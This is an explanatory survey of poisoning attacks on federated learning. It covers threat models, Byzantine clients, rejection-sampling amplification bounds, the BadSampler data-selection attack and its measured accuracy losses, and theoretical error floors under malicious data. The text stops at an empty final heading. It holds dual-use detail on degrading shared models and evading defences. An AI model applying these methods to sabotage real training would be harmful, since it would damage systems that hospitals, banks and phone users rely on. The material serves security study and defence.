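# Federated learning when some clients are adversarial

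## What is federated learning, and what can adversarial clients control?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each client, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, which hold messages and photos that make good training data but that few people would want to upload. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 Google was using the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in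 Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

The participants are called clients. Each client sends back an update, and the server combines the updates with a function called the aggregation rule.

Federated learning protects privacy by keeping clients' data hidden from the server. As *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) points out, this means the server can't check the data, and it has no control over the updates either. An attacker who controls a few clients can therefore send dishonest updates to the shared model.

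### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template that covers McMahan's algorithm and many later ones:

1. The server picks some clients from those that are eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The picked clients download the current parameters and a training program.
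3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means splitting the examples into small batches and, batch by batch, nudging the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error. The difference between the parameters at the end and at the start is the client's update.
4. The server collects the updates and averages them. Once enough clients have reported, it may drop the stragglers.
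5. The server adds the average to the model, and the next round begins.

Write wₜ for the parameters at the start of round t, Δᵢ for the update of client i and nᵢ for the number of examples that client i holds. The default aggregation rule is then a weighted average:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ (nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ) · Δᵢ

Both sums run over the clients picked in that round. McMahan and colleagues print the formula with a sum over all clients, but only the picked ones train, so the weights don't add up to one unless every client takes part. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the parameter moves by 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.06 = +0.05. If all clients hold the same number of examples, every picked client counts equally.

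Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone. Step 2 provides this shared starting point in every round.

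A single update can reveal a lot about a user. In a word-prediction model, some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of an update can show which words the user typed recently. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation uses cryptography to let it learn that sum without learning any single update, including a poisoned one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the sum.

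### Phones and institutions

Federated learning systems come in two sizes, and the difference matters a great deal to an attacker. In a cross-device system, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues, whose figures date from 2019 to 2021, report a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the picked devices fail or drop out each round, and a given device will probably take part in training a model at most once.

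In a cross-silo system, the clients are institutions, such as hospitals or banks that can't legally pool their records. There are between two and about a hundred clients, and the server can identify each one. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that all of them train in every round.

An adversary with a single phone gets perhaps one chance to submit an update, which is diluted among hundreds or thousands of others, while an adversary inside a single hospital contributes to every round with a weight of 1% or more. But phones are anonymous, so one person can pose as many of them (a Sybil attack). It would be much harder to add fake hospitals to a consortium whose members are identified and have signed contracts with each other.

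### What the adversary wants, knows and can reach

An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse overall, while a targeted attack aims to make it get certain chosen inputs wrong. An adversary may also want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose training set includes green cars with a small visual mark and the label "bird". Anyone who later adds the mark to a picture of a green car can make the model classify it as a bird. The feature can also be a natural one, so that the model classifies all green cars as birds and nobody has to alter the picture. These categories can overlap. An attack that spoils the model for everyone except a small group is nominally untargeted but closely resembles a targeted one.

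Shejwalkar and colleagues make a fair case that untargeted attacks can be hard to notice. If an attack lowers a model's accuracy by a few points, the provider often has no benchmark for how accurate the model would have been without it.

Researchers disagree about whether the adversary can see the model. Avent and colleagues hold that attackers in federated learning can generally inspect it, because the server sends it to the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it most practical to assume that the attacker sees neither the model's parameters nor its outputs. They can both be right, because a client can receive a model without its owner being able to read it. A phone's owner can't get at the weights in memory without breaking into the software. The phone's keyboard also uses a different copy of the model from the one in training, so typing test sentences into it reveals nothing about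 the current round. An institution that runs its own servers can inspect the model it receives. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the adversary sees the honest data only of the clients it has corrupted, which seems a sensible default for a system designed to keep each client's data local.

Attacks also differ in how much access the adversary has to the client. In data poisoning, the adversary changes a client's training data, but the training software runs as intended. In model poisoning, the adversary also controls the software and can make the client send any update. Theorists call a client that may send arbitrary messages a Byzantine client and use it as their worst case. A Byzantine client can reproduce any data-poisoning attack by sending the update that the poisoned data would have produced, but the reverse doesn't hold. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model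 component that outputs the larger of two numbers, x and y. Its slope with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no training data can make it 50, but a client that writes its own update can use 50 anyway.

If the smallest of the three clients above, with a weight of 0.1, wants the parameter to move by −1 instead of +0.05, it has to send −10.3, because the other two contribute +0.03 between them and 0.1 × (−10.3) + 0.03 = −1. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues restate the general result that under any weighted average, one Byzantine client can force any outcome if it knows what the others send. It usually doesn't know, but near the end of training the updates change little from round to round, so the attacker can estimate the sum of the others' updates from the previous round. An update of −10.3 is also easy to spot among values around 0.1, if anyone can inspect the individual updates.

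It is unclear how much weaker data poisoning is than model poisoning in general. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, but say they know of no formal statement of this. An adversary can corrupt more clients with data poisoning, though, because getting bad data into a device is far easier than taking over its software.

The last dimension is timing. An adversary may poison its clients once, before training starts, or adapt the attack from round to round. Two settings each for access, knowledge of the model and timing give eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that only two matter in practice for untargeted attacks: poisoning data once without seeing the model, and poisoning updates repeatedly while seeing it. They reason that an attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to, while one who can see it must have broken into the device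 and might as well send harmful updates directly.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument for ruling out adaptive data poisoning is persuasive for phones but seems less so for institutions. An employee there might legitimately see the model in every round and help prepare the data, yet have no way to alter the training software. That person can adapt the poisoned data as the model changes.

### Notation

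In a system of 100 clients with 1,000 examples each, an adversary might corrupt ten clients and control half the data of each one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of clients | 100 |
| f | number of corrupted clients | 10 |
| α = f/N | corrupted share | 10% |
| n | examples per client | 1,000 |
| p | adversarial share of a corrupted client's data | 50% |
| q = pα | overall adversarial share | 5% |
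| μ | probability of a bad outcome without an attack | 2% |

The adversary controls 10 × 500 = 5,000 of 100,000 examples, or 5%. The 5% figure assumes that all clients hold equal amounts of data. If each of the ten corrupted clients held 3,000 examples, again half of them adversarial, q would be 15,000 out of 120,000, or 12.5%, while α would still be 10%. Under model poisoning, the updates need not come from any data, so q is no longer meaningful and α is the relevant measure.

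The quantities p and μ come from *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019). A value of p below 1 describes an adversary who controls only part of the data a client collects, or who limits the tampering to avoid suspicion. At p = 1, the adversary controls the client's whole contribution.

The "bad outcome" in the definition of μ can be any property of the finished model that someone cares about, such as misjudging a particular loan application. Training involves chance, so even an honest run sometimes ends this way. In the table, this happens in 2% of honest runs, and the attacker wants to make the bad outcome more likely.

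One complication is that α describes the whole population, while the server averages only the clients it has picked. If it picks 20 of the 100 clients at random, it will draw two corrupted ones on average, but it will draw none in about 9.5% of rounds and five or more in about 2.5%. With phones the draws are more lopsided still. If one phone in a thousand is corrupted and the server picks 50 per round, some 95% of rounds contain no corrupted client at all. (Which values of α are realistic is a question for experiments and cost estimates.)

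### Three meanings of re-running

An adversary is stronger if it can test an attack before committing to it. But "re-running the training" can mean three different things, each of which requires different capabilities.

An attacker can simulate the remaining rounds of training before deciding what to submit in the real one. It starts from the current model, generates plausible data for the honest clients, runs the rounds on its own machine and examines the resulting model. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, uses this approach in its rejection-sampling attacks. The attacker doesn't need to break into the server or control any client's software, but it does need fresh samples from the honest clients' data distributions, which the theorem assumes are available.

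In the theorem, the attacker also sees everything that the parties have sent so far. In federated learning, clients don't share their examples, and secure aggregation hides their individual updates too. Under plain averaging, the current parameters can partly replace that history, because earlier rounds affect later ones only through the parameters. The honest clients' data remain hidden, however, so the attacker's simulation is only as good as the data substituted for them. A hospital that treats much the same kinds of patients as its partners probably has a decent substitute in its own records, and simulating a hundred clients takes little compute. An attacker with a handful of phones would first have to extract the model from one of them, and would then have to imitate the typing of millions of strangers.

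A client can also repeat its local training and choose which update to send. The result of step 3 depends partly on chance, such as how the program splits the examples into batches, so a client that trains ten times gets ten slightly different updates and can send the one that best suits its purpose. To do this, an adversary must control the client's software, or at least have a working copy of the training program and a way to submit the result. An adversary with access only to the data gets one run per round and never sees the resulting update. The server can't easily detect the selection, because it receives only one update, which honest training might have produced. The client is limited mostly by time, because the server drops clients that respond too late.

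Only the server's operator can repeat a whole round. The operator can redraw the clients until it gets a selection it wants, or average the same updates again without one client to see what difference that client made. Without special hardware, the operator can do both directly. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that both remain possible even when the server's program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, because the operator can restore an old saved state and run the program again from there.

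Redrawing becomes much more useful if the operator also works with the corrupted clients. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), which proposes a secure-aggregation protocol, considers this kind of collusion, though there the colluders aim to expose a victim's update. In the example with 100 clients, an operator who knows which ten are corrupted and wants at least five of them among the 20 picked would need about 40 draws on average. Corrupted clients would then make up at least 25% of that round, although α in the population is still 10%.

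## What does an attacker gain by re-running the training?

An attacker who can simulate the rest of the training can make almost any bad outcome more likely, as long as that outcome sometimes happens in honest runs. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved this for all learning methods and aggregation rules, under assumptions that federated learning only partly meets. The guaranteed gain is modest when the adversary's share of the data, q, is small. If an outcome occurs in 5% of honest runs and q is 10%, the attack raises it to at least about 6.7%. The simulations also take a lot of computation, so a client with little computing power would use a less demanding attack, such as choosing which of its own examples to train on.

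### (k,p)-poisoning

Mahloujifar and colleagues call their attack model (k,p)-poisoning, where k is the number of corrupted parties (f in the notation above). The clients take turns, each drawing a labelled example from its own distribution and showing it to everyone. After the last turn, a fixed rule produces a trained model from the whole list. The distributions can differ between clients, and a client can also share a batch of examples or an update on its turn, so the attack model covers federated learning.

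The adversary picks its f clients before training starts. When one of them takes its turn, the adversary can replace the distribution the client would honestly draw from. The replacement may depend on everything sent so far but must stay within statistical distance p of the honest distribution. Statistical distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 30% of a hospital's records concern smokers and p is 0.1, the adversary can raise that share to at most 40%. A simple way to stay within the limit is to choose the example with probability p and otherwise let the client draw honestly.

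The attack in the theorem sends only examples that the client could have drawn honestly. If the honest data contain no wrong labels, the poisoned data don't either, so someone who checks the records one at a time will find nothing wrong.

The model grew out of an older one, p-tampering, in which the adversary controls each example independently with probability p. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017), by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, studied p-tampering for a single source of data. Corrupting whole clients breaks the independence, because the adversary reaches either all of a client's turns or none of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore needed a proof that allows any correlation, as long as each example has the same overall chance q = pα of falling under the adversary's control.

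### Rejection sampling

When a corrupted client is about to send an example, the adversary draws a candidate from the client's honest distribution and simulates everything that would follow, including all the other clients' later examples and the training of the final model. If the simulated model shows the bad outcome, the adversary submits the candidate.

If the simulated training doesn't end badly with the first candidate example, an adversary using one-rejection sampling draws a fresh example and submits it untested. In repeated rejection sampling, the adversary keeps testing new candidates until a simulation ends badly.

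The simulated future won't come true, since the honest clients will draw other examples, but candidates that favour the bad outcome pass the test more often, so the submitted examples tilt in that direction. For example, if half of all candidates are of type A, which leads to the bad outcome 8% of the time, and half are of type B, which leads to it 2% of the time, the honest chance of the bad outcome is 5%. A single real example would matter far less. Under repeated rejection sampling, the adversary submits type A with probability 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.05 = 80%, which raises the chance of the bad outcome to 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%. One-rejection sampling submits type A only 51.5% of the time and raises the chance to 5.09%, because 95% of candidates fail the test and most of the submitted examples are untested replacements. For a single example, repeated rejection sampling always gains 1/μ times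 as much as one-rejection sampling, where μ is the honest chance, which makes the gain 20 times as large here.

### The size of the gain

For a yes/no outcome, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that repeated rejection sampling raises the probability from μ to at least

μ^(1−q)

A version that gives up after a fixed number of tries can come as close to this as the attacker likes. The bound gives these values:

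| Honest probability μ | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.14% | 0.20% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.26% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 22% |
| 20% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 23.5% | 45% |

The probability of a rare outcome grows by a larger factor but stays small. At q = 10%, the guaranteed increase is at most about four percentage points for any μ.

The proof descends from work on coin tossing in cryptography, where several parties who distrust each other produce a random bit by exchanging messages, and cheaters try to make it come up heads. If "heads" means that the model has the bad property, an attack on the coin becomes an attack on the training. Ben-Or and Linial, in *Collective Coin Flipping* (1989), had already proved a bound of this form for cheaters with unlimited computing power. Haitner and Omri later showed that repeated rejection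 sampling achieves it with two parties. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the result to any number of parties and to partial control, with a proof that is short enough to sketch:

1. Imagine that the adversary controls every example. Repeated rejection sampling then reproduces exactly those honest runs that end badly. They used to make up a share μ of all runs and now make up all of them, so each has become 1/μ times as likely.
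2. Split this factor among the examples. Each one contributes the chance of the bad outcome just after it, divided by the chance just before it. When the ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except 1/μ.
3. If the adversary controls only some examples, a run becomes more or less likely by the product of those examples' ratios alone.
4. Now average over a random choice of controlled examples. The ordinary average of positive numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean. In the geometric mean, each ratio has the exponent q, because the adversary controls each example with probability q. The result is (1/μ)^q.
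5. A bad run therefore becomes at least μ^(−q) times as likely on average. The bad runs had a total probability of μ, so they now have at least μ × μ^(−q) = μ^(1−q).

With two clients and μ = 1/20, a bad run might have ratios that multiply to 2 for the first client and 10 for the second. Corrupting one of the two at random makes this run 2 or 10 times as likely, an average of 6 times, while the geometric mean is only √20, about 4.5.

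The 2018 version of the paper also claims a larger gain, from μ to μ + q(1 − μ), which would turn 5% into 14.5% at q = 10%. This formula can't be right, because it gives probability q to an outcome that no honest run can produce (μ = 0), and the attack uses only examples that honest clients could have sent. The 2019 version states μ^(1−q) instead.

No attack can guarantee the bad outcome with probability higher than μ^(1−q) against every learning method. Suppose the bad outcome requires each of the N clients to draw a certain kind of record, and each does so independently with probability μ^(1/N). An adversary with full control of f clients can make those f draws certain but cannot affect the others, so the bad outcome has probability exactly μ^(1−α).

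Many systems are easier to manipulate than the bound suggests. Suppose 100 clients each toss a fair coin and the outcome is bad if at least 59 show heads, which happens in about 4.4% of honest runs. With ten corrupted clients, the bound guarantees the attacker a bad outcome in at least 6.0% of runs, but ten clients that always send heads achieve about 23%. Repeated rejection sampling itself achieves only about 7% if the ten clients send first. If they send last, it achieves 23%, because the attacker has no honest tosses left to guess and can keep redrawing until it has the heads it needs. Plain averaging adds up contributions much as this vote does, so a real attacker may well beat the bound.

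The guarantee is much weaker for quantities that vary by degrees, such as a model's error rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the attack also raises the average of such a quantity, by an amount that depends on how much it varies from one honest run to the next. If the error rate averages 10% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the guaranteed increase at q = 10% is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The attacker does better by targeting a yes/no event, such as the error rate exceeding 12% or the model rejecting a particular loan application.

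### The cost of the simulations

At the first example it controls, the attacker needs to simulate training 1/μ times on average to find a run that ends badly. That is 20 times if μ is 5% and 1,000 times if it is 0.1%. Later, the number falls if the run so far has made the bad outcome more likely and rises if honest examples have made it much less likely.

In a system with 100 clients and 1,000 examples each, an adversary who fully controls ten clients chooses 10,000 examples. At 20 simulated trainings per example, it needs about 200,000 trainings. The theorem also allows it to choose whole updates instead of single examples, which reduces the work to 1,000 choices (ten clients over 100 rounds), or about 20,000 trainings. If each training takes a minute, a single machine needs about two weeks, and less in practice because the simulations get shorter as the real training nears its end.

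Mahloujifar and colleagues prove their bound for a far larger number of tries. With 100,000 examples in total and μ = 5%, their formula gives about a billion tries per controlled example to come within one percentage point of μ^(1−q). Most of these tries are needed only for runs in which the bad outcome has become nearly impossible. While the chance of that outcome is still 5%, an attacker who stops after 100 tries will succeed more than 99% of the time.

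The attack is therefore practical for a small model that predicts credit risk. For a model that takes weeks to train in a data centre, choosing the first example would take about 20 times as much computation as the whole project. The attacker could wait until only a few rounds remain, but could then influence only the data in those rounds. It could also run the simulations on a smaller stand-in model, but the theorem's guarantee would then no longer hold.

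### How well the assumptions fit

The simulations require fresh samples like those of the honest clients, which a hospital can approximate far better than the owner of a few phones. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume an attacker can get any message encrypted, even if few real attackers could. The assumption makes sense for designing secure systems, because clients' data may leak over time, but it overstates what a typical attacker can do. An attacker with poor samples selects examples that would do harm if the clients' data resembled those samples, so the gain on the real data may be small or even negative.

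The bound also depends on the clients taking turns. Suppose two clients each send a random bit and the outcome is bad if the bits match, so that μ is 50%. A corrupted client that goes second can copy the other's bit and succeed every time, while one that goes first gains nothing. The average success rate is 75%, which is above the lower bound of 71%. If both clients send at the same time, a corrupted client succeeds only 50% of the time and the bound fails.

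Clients in the same federated round don't see each other's updates before sending their own. Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that their attack needs only the state of the shared model after the previous round, but in their formal model only one client sends an update in each round. This difference probably matters less over hundreds of rounds, because corrupted clients have many chances to react to what the honest ones sent earlier.

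The guarantee is an average over all possible sets of f clients. At least one set must therefore reach the bound, but a given set may gain nothing, as the same example shows. An outsider who can choose which hospital to break into might find one that helps the attack, while an employee who wants to sabotage the model can only use the hospital where she works.

The proof also fixes the set of corrupted clients before training begins. An adversary that could choose which clients to corrupt during training, after seeing whose data mattered, would be at least as strong. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open how much stronger it would be.

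The attacker must know how the server combines the contributions, including any defences, so that it can simulate them. The guarantee then holds against those defences as well. For yes/no outcomes, the messages must also fully determine the final model. A server that makes secret random choices can weaken the guarantee. If the server's private coin alone decides the outcome, the clients can't influence it at all. Randomness that the attacker can observe doesn't weaken the guarantee.

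Finally, the attack requires an outcome that already varies. It amplifies an existing weakness, so it achieves nothing if μ is zero. For most backdoors, μ is probably close to zero. An honest model has almost no chance of classifying a green car with one particular mark as a bird, so an attacker who wants that behaviour would mislabel some pictures instead of waiting for a simulation to produce it by chance. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on specific learning methods often achieve more than their universal one.

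*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* concludes that a system that might be attacked has to perform much better without an attack than one that never will be. To keep the probability of a bad outcome under attack below 1%, μ has to be below about 0.6% when q is 10%, and below 0.01% when q is 50%. These are minimum requirements, since better attacks may exist, and they are one reason to ask whether more data would lower μ.

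### Re-running on a single client

A client that can't simulate a hundred others can still repeat its own training and send the update that best serves its attack. The updates differ partly because each training step starts from where the last one ended, so the order of the examples affects the result.

Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0. One example pulls it towards +1, another pulls it towards −1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. If the positive example comes first, the parameter moves to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the reverse order, it ends at +0.01. The two results differ by 0.02, although each step was about 0.1 long. With steps that cover a thousandth of the distance, the difference shrinks to 0.000002. In general, the sum of the pulls is the same in every order, and the order changes the result only by an amount proportional to the square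 of the step size.

If the updates from random batch orders follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a client that picks the best of ten will get one about 1.5σ beyond the average in the direction it wants. When ten of 100 equally weighted clients do this, they shift the combined update by about 0.15σ per round. Random variation in all the clients' batch orders also shifts it by about 0.1σ, but in no consistent direction. Over 100 rounds, the selected shifts would add up to 15σ and the random ones to only about 1σ. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker because σ is tiny when the steps are small, and the honest clients pull the model back once its error grows. Hardware that held each client to its first run would remove the choice.

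An attacker can do more by designing the order of the training data than by drawing it at random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which a model received its data, and tested this on image and language benchmarks. They report that a single pass through the data in a hostile order can slow learning or even erase all progress so far, and that ordering alone can plant a backdoor. But their attacker orders all the training data, while a corrupted client orders only its own and the server averages its update with many others.

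In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) tested ordering in a federated setting alongside a stronger method, in which the client also chooses which examples to use and how often. All the examples are genuine and correctly labelled. The client looks for a selection that the model fits reasonably well in training but that makes it worse on new data. The client judges each example's difficulty with its own small model, so it doesn't need to read the shared model's parameters.

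BadSampler comes in two versions. The simpler one ranks the client's examples by difficulty and trains only on the hardest, usually 64 of them (two batches of 32). The other uses reinforcement learning to choose a level of difficulty, based on how the errors on the training data and on held-out data are distributed, and favours examples near that level. Its reward is the increase in the small model's error on the held-out data. This version re-runs training on a small scale, since the client tries a selection on its own model, observes the damage and adjusts.

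Liu and colleagues used 100 clients, ten of which were corrupted. The server picked ten clients per round for 250 rounds, so an average round included one corrupted client. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under plain averaging.

| | Logistic regression, images of clothing | Small neural network, photos of ten kinds of object | ResNet-18 (a larger network), same photos |
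|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 85.1% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Loss from flipped labels | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Loss from data ordering | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Loss from hardest examples only | 9.2 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Loss from learned selection | 13.0 | 19.3 | 10.4 |

With five corrupted clients instead of ten, the small network lost 7.3 points to the simpler version of the attack and 8.6 to the learned version. The attack also worked when the clients' data differed. Across six defences that filter or down-weight suspicious updates, the small network still lost between 8.5 and 12.9 points to the learned version, and between 1.6 and 2.9 to data ordering.

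These are large losses for one client in ten that trains on correct data, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. The 18- and 19-point figures come from a batch size of 32, the best of the four tested for the attacker. At the other sizes, the losses were 8 to 10 points with the simpler version and 11 to 14 with the learned one. The attack is also less stealthy than it was designed to be. The small network's accuracy on the training data fell from 64% to 44% under the simpler version and to 49% under the learned one, so a server that monitored training accuracy would have noticed. The learned version came closer to that aim on ResNet-18, where training accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%.

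Liu and colleagues ran both versions for ten rounds on a server with a single graphics card. The simpler version took 86 seconds and the learned one took 156. Those times are negligible compared with the time needed for thousands of simulated trainings, but neither version is guaranteed to succeed against any other model.

Liu and colleagues call BadSampler a data-poisoning attack, and they consider it practical partly because the attacker needs only read access to the client's data. But the attacker must also control part of the client's software to make it feed in the examples in the chosen order. Someone who can edit only the data could probably get much of the effect of the simpler version by deleting the easy records before training starts.

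## What share of adversarial data makes learning fail?

If an adversary controls a share q of a pooled training set, no ordinary learning method can guarantee an error below q, however much data there is. If the adversary controls whole clients, no guarantee holds once half the clients are corrupted. Guarantees can fail at a much smaller share when the honest clients hold very different data. For example, ten corrupted clients out of 100 would be enough if only ten honest clients had data relevant to the question.

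### Pooled data

Suppose the server gathers every client's examples in one pile, and the adversary gets to replace each example with probability q. If ten of 100 equally large clients are wholly adversarial, q and α are both 10%. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary of this kind who knows the correct answers, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm. They showed that no learner can guarantee an error, meaning the share of new inputs it gets wrong, below

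q / (1 − q)

At q = 10%, the floor is 11.1%. Kearns and Li call their proof technique the method of induced distributions. The adversary arranges matters so that two different truths lead to the same data. Suppose a bank sees two types of loan applicant, common and rare. Common applicants always repay. Rare applicants make up 11.1% of the total, and either all of them repay or all of them default. Whenever the adversary gets to replace an example, it inserts a rare applicant with the wrong label. The training set then contains:

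- 80% common applicants (0.9 × 88.9%),
- 10% rare applicants with the correct label (0.9 × 11.1%),
- 10% rare applicants with the wrong label.

Half of the rare applicants in the data are labeled as having repaid and half as having defaulted, whichever label is correct. The learner has to choose one label for the group, and if the other is correct, it will be wrong about all 11.1% of applicants. More data would not help, because the split would stay even. For other values of q, the rare group has to be just large enough for its correct examples to equal the wrong ones in number, so its size ε satisfies (1 − q)ε = q, which gives the formula.

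The floor reaches 50% when q is one third, and the learner might as well guess. This floor applies to rules that always give the same answer to the same input. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that randomized rules can do better. If the bank in the example tossed a coin for each rare applicant, it would be wrong about only 5.6% of all applicants, whichever of the two possible truths held, but few banks could defend such a policy.

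Getting close to the lowest possible error also takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples to reach an error of ε, where Δ is the distance between q and ε/(1 + ε), the share of adversarial data at which that error becomes impossible. If q is 10%, this is about 45 examples for an error of 20% and about 2,350 for an error of 12%, ignoring constant factors.

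An adversary that sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt can do more damage. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved in 2002 that the error floor is then 2q, or 20% in the example. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) restates their result that no method can get below 2q with a probability of more than one half. If 20% of applicants are rare, the adversary flips the labels of half of them, so their labels are again split evenly between correct and wrong. Each flip removes a correct example and adds a wrong one. An adversary that can't choose which examples to corrupt wastes most of its replacements on common applicants, whose correct labels are already known.

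An adversary that breaks into ten hospitals before seeing any data resembles the one in Kearns and Li's model. In federated learning nobody sees all the data, so 11.1% is probably the better guide.

These floors are close to the best possible. If some available hypothesis fits the honest data perfectly, a learner can search for the one that disagrees with the fewest examples, and its error will be proportional to q against either adversary, but the search may take far too long. Blanc and colleagues showed that for efficient algorithms that must work on every distribution of inputs, both adversaries are about equally hard to resist. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap between them can be arbitrarily large, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. For example, on one learning problem, an efficient algorithm tolerates some share of randomly placed corruption, but no efficient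 algorithm reaches 51% accuracy against an adversary that corrupts only a hundredth of that share but chooses where.

Blanc and colleagues built these problems from cryptographic functions, so the gap may never appear in ordinary data. They also show that the gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that adding the same input twice with opposite labels doesn't change the result.

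### An attacker who cares about a single input

A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data only wants to change one decision. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of attack. The attacker sees the training set, knows which input the model will be tested on, and can replace up to a fraction q of the examples. The paper measures the share of inputs on which such an attacker could force a mistake.

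If some hypothesis fits the honest data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to d × q, where q is the attacker's share of the data and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available hypotheses can label in every possible combination. The factor d arises because the attacker can concentrate his data on one kind of input. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of applicant, and the right answer for one kind reveals nothing about the others, so that d is 10. An attacker with 1% of the data can put all of it into his own kind, where it makes up about 10% of the data.

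Hanneke and colleagues achieve this error by splitting the training set into blocks, training a model on each block and taking a majority vote of the models. With 100,000 examples and q = 0.1%, the attacker can replace 100 examples. The method makes about 700 blocks of 143 examples, so the attacker can affect at most 100 of the 700 votes and can change the outcome only for inputs that at least 250 of the honest models get wrong. If the honest models are wrong about 2% of inputs on average, at most 5.6% of inputs can have that many wrong votes. With more blocks, the attacker would control a smaller share of the votes, but each model would learn from less data and make more mistakes.

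The margin of the vote also shows how secure a prediction is. If 600 models vote for one answer and 100 for the other, an attacker has to replace at least 250 examples to change the result. The bank can compute this number for each applicant. It guarantees only that the prediction is stable, since all 600 models could be wrong.

Real outcomes are usually noisy, so two loan applicants with identical records may still differ in whether they repay. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner to roughly twice the lowest error possible without an attack. Suppose 10,000 past applicants have identical records, and each was equally likely to repay or default. The best prediction for the next one is wrong half the time. The number who repaid has a standard deviation of 50, so it will almost certainly be within 200 of 5,000. An attacker who knows what the next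 applicant will do can replace about 200 records, or 2%, and tip the majority to the wrong outcome nearly every time, which raises the error from 50% to almost 100%.

A learner can limit this damage by randomizing. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that a randomized learner can hold the extra error to about √(d × q), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better in general. In the loan example with q at 1%, the learner would gradually raise its probability of predicting "repay" as the observed repayment rate goes from 40% to 60%, instead of switching abruptly from "default" to "repay" at 50%. An attacker who shifts the rate by one percentage point then changes that probability by only five points. Chornomaz and colleagues also construct a learner that does equally well when the attacker sees its random choices.

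Noise still raises the extra error considerably. With d = 1 and q = 1%, the extra error is on the order of 10%, compared with 1% for noise-free data. More examples don't reliably reduce it, because for every learner there is a distribution on which the extra error returns to this level at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Half of the clients

The server may be able to make use of the fact that the adversarial examples all belong to certain clients. In the loan example, ten banks would report that rare applicants default and 90 would report that they repay, or the other way round. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm with a record of which client supplied each example can get below the floors for pooled data if fewer than half the clients are corrupted, honest clients draw from the same distribution, and each has enough examples.

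When half the clients are corrupted, the honest clients no longer form a majority. Suppose 50 of 100 clients hold data for which the best value of a parameter is 0, and the other 50 hold data for which it is 1,000. The server receives the same updates whichever group is corrupted, so no aggregation rule can tell which value is correct. If the server settles on 500, it is off by 500 in both cases, and the adversary could make the error larger by using a million instead of 1,000. The server needs outside information, such as a trusted set of reference data or knowledge that a particular client is honest.

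### Differences between honest clients

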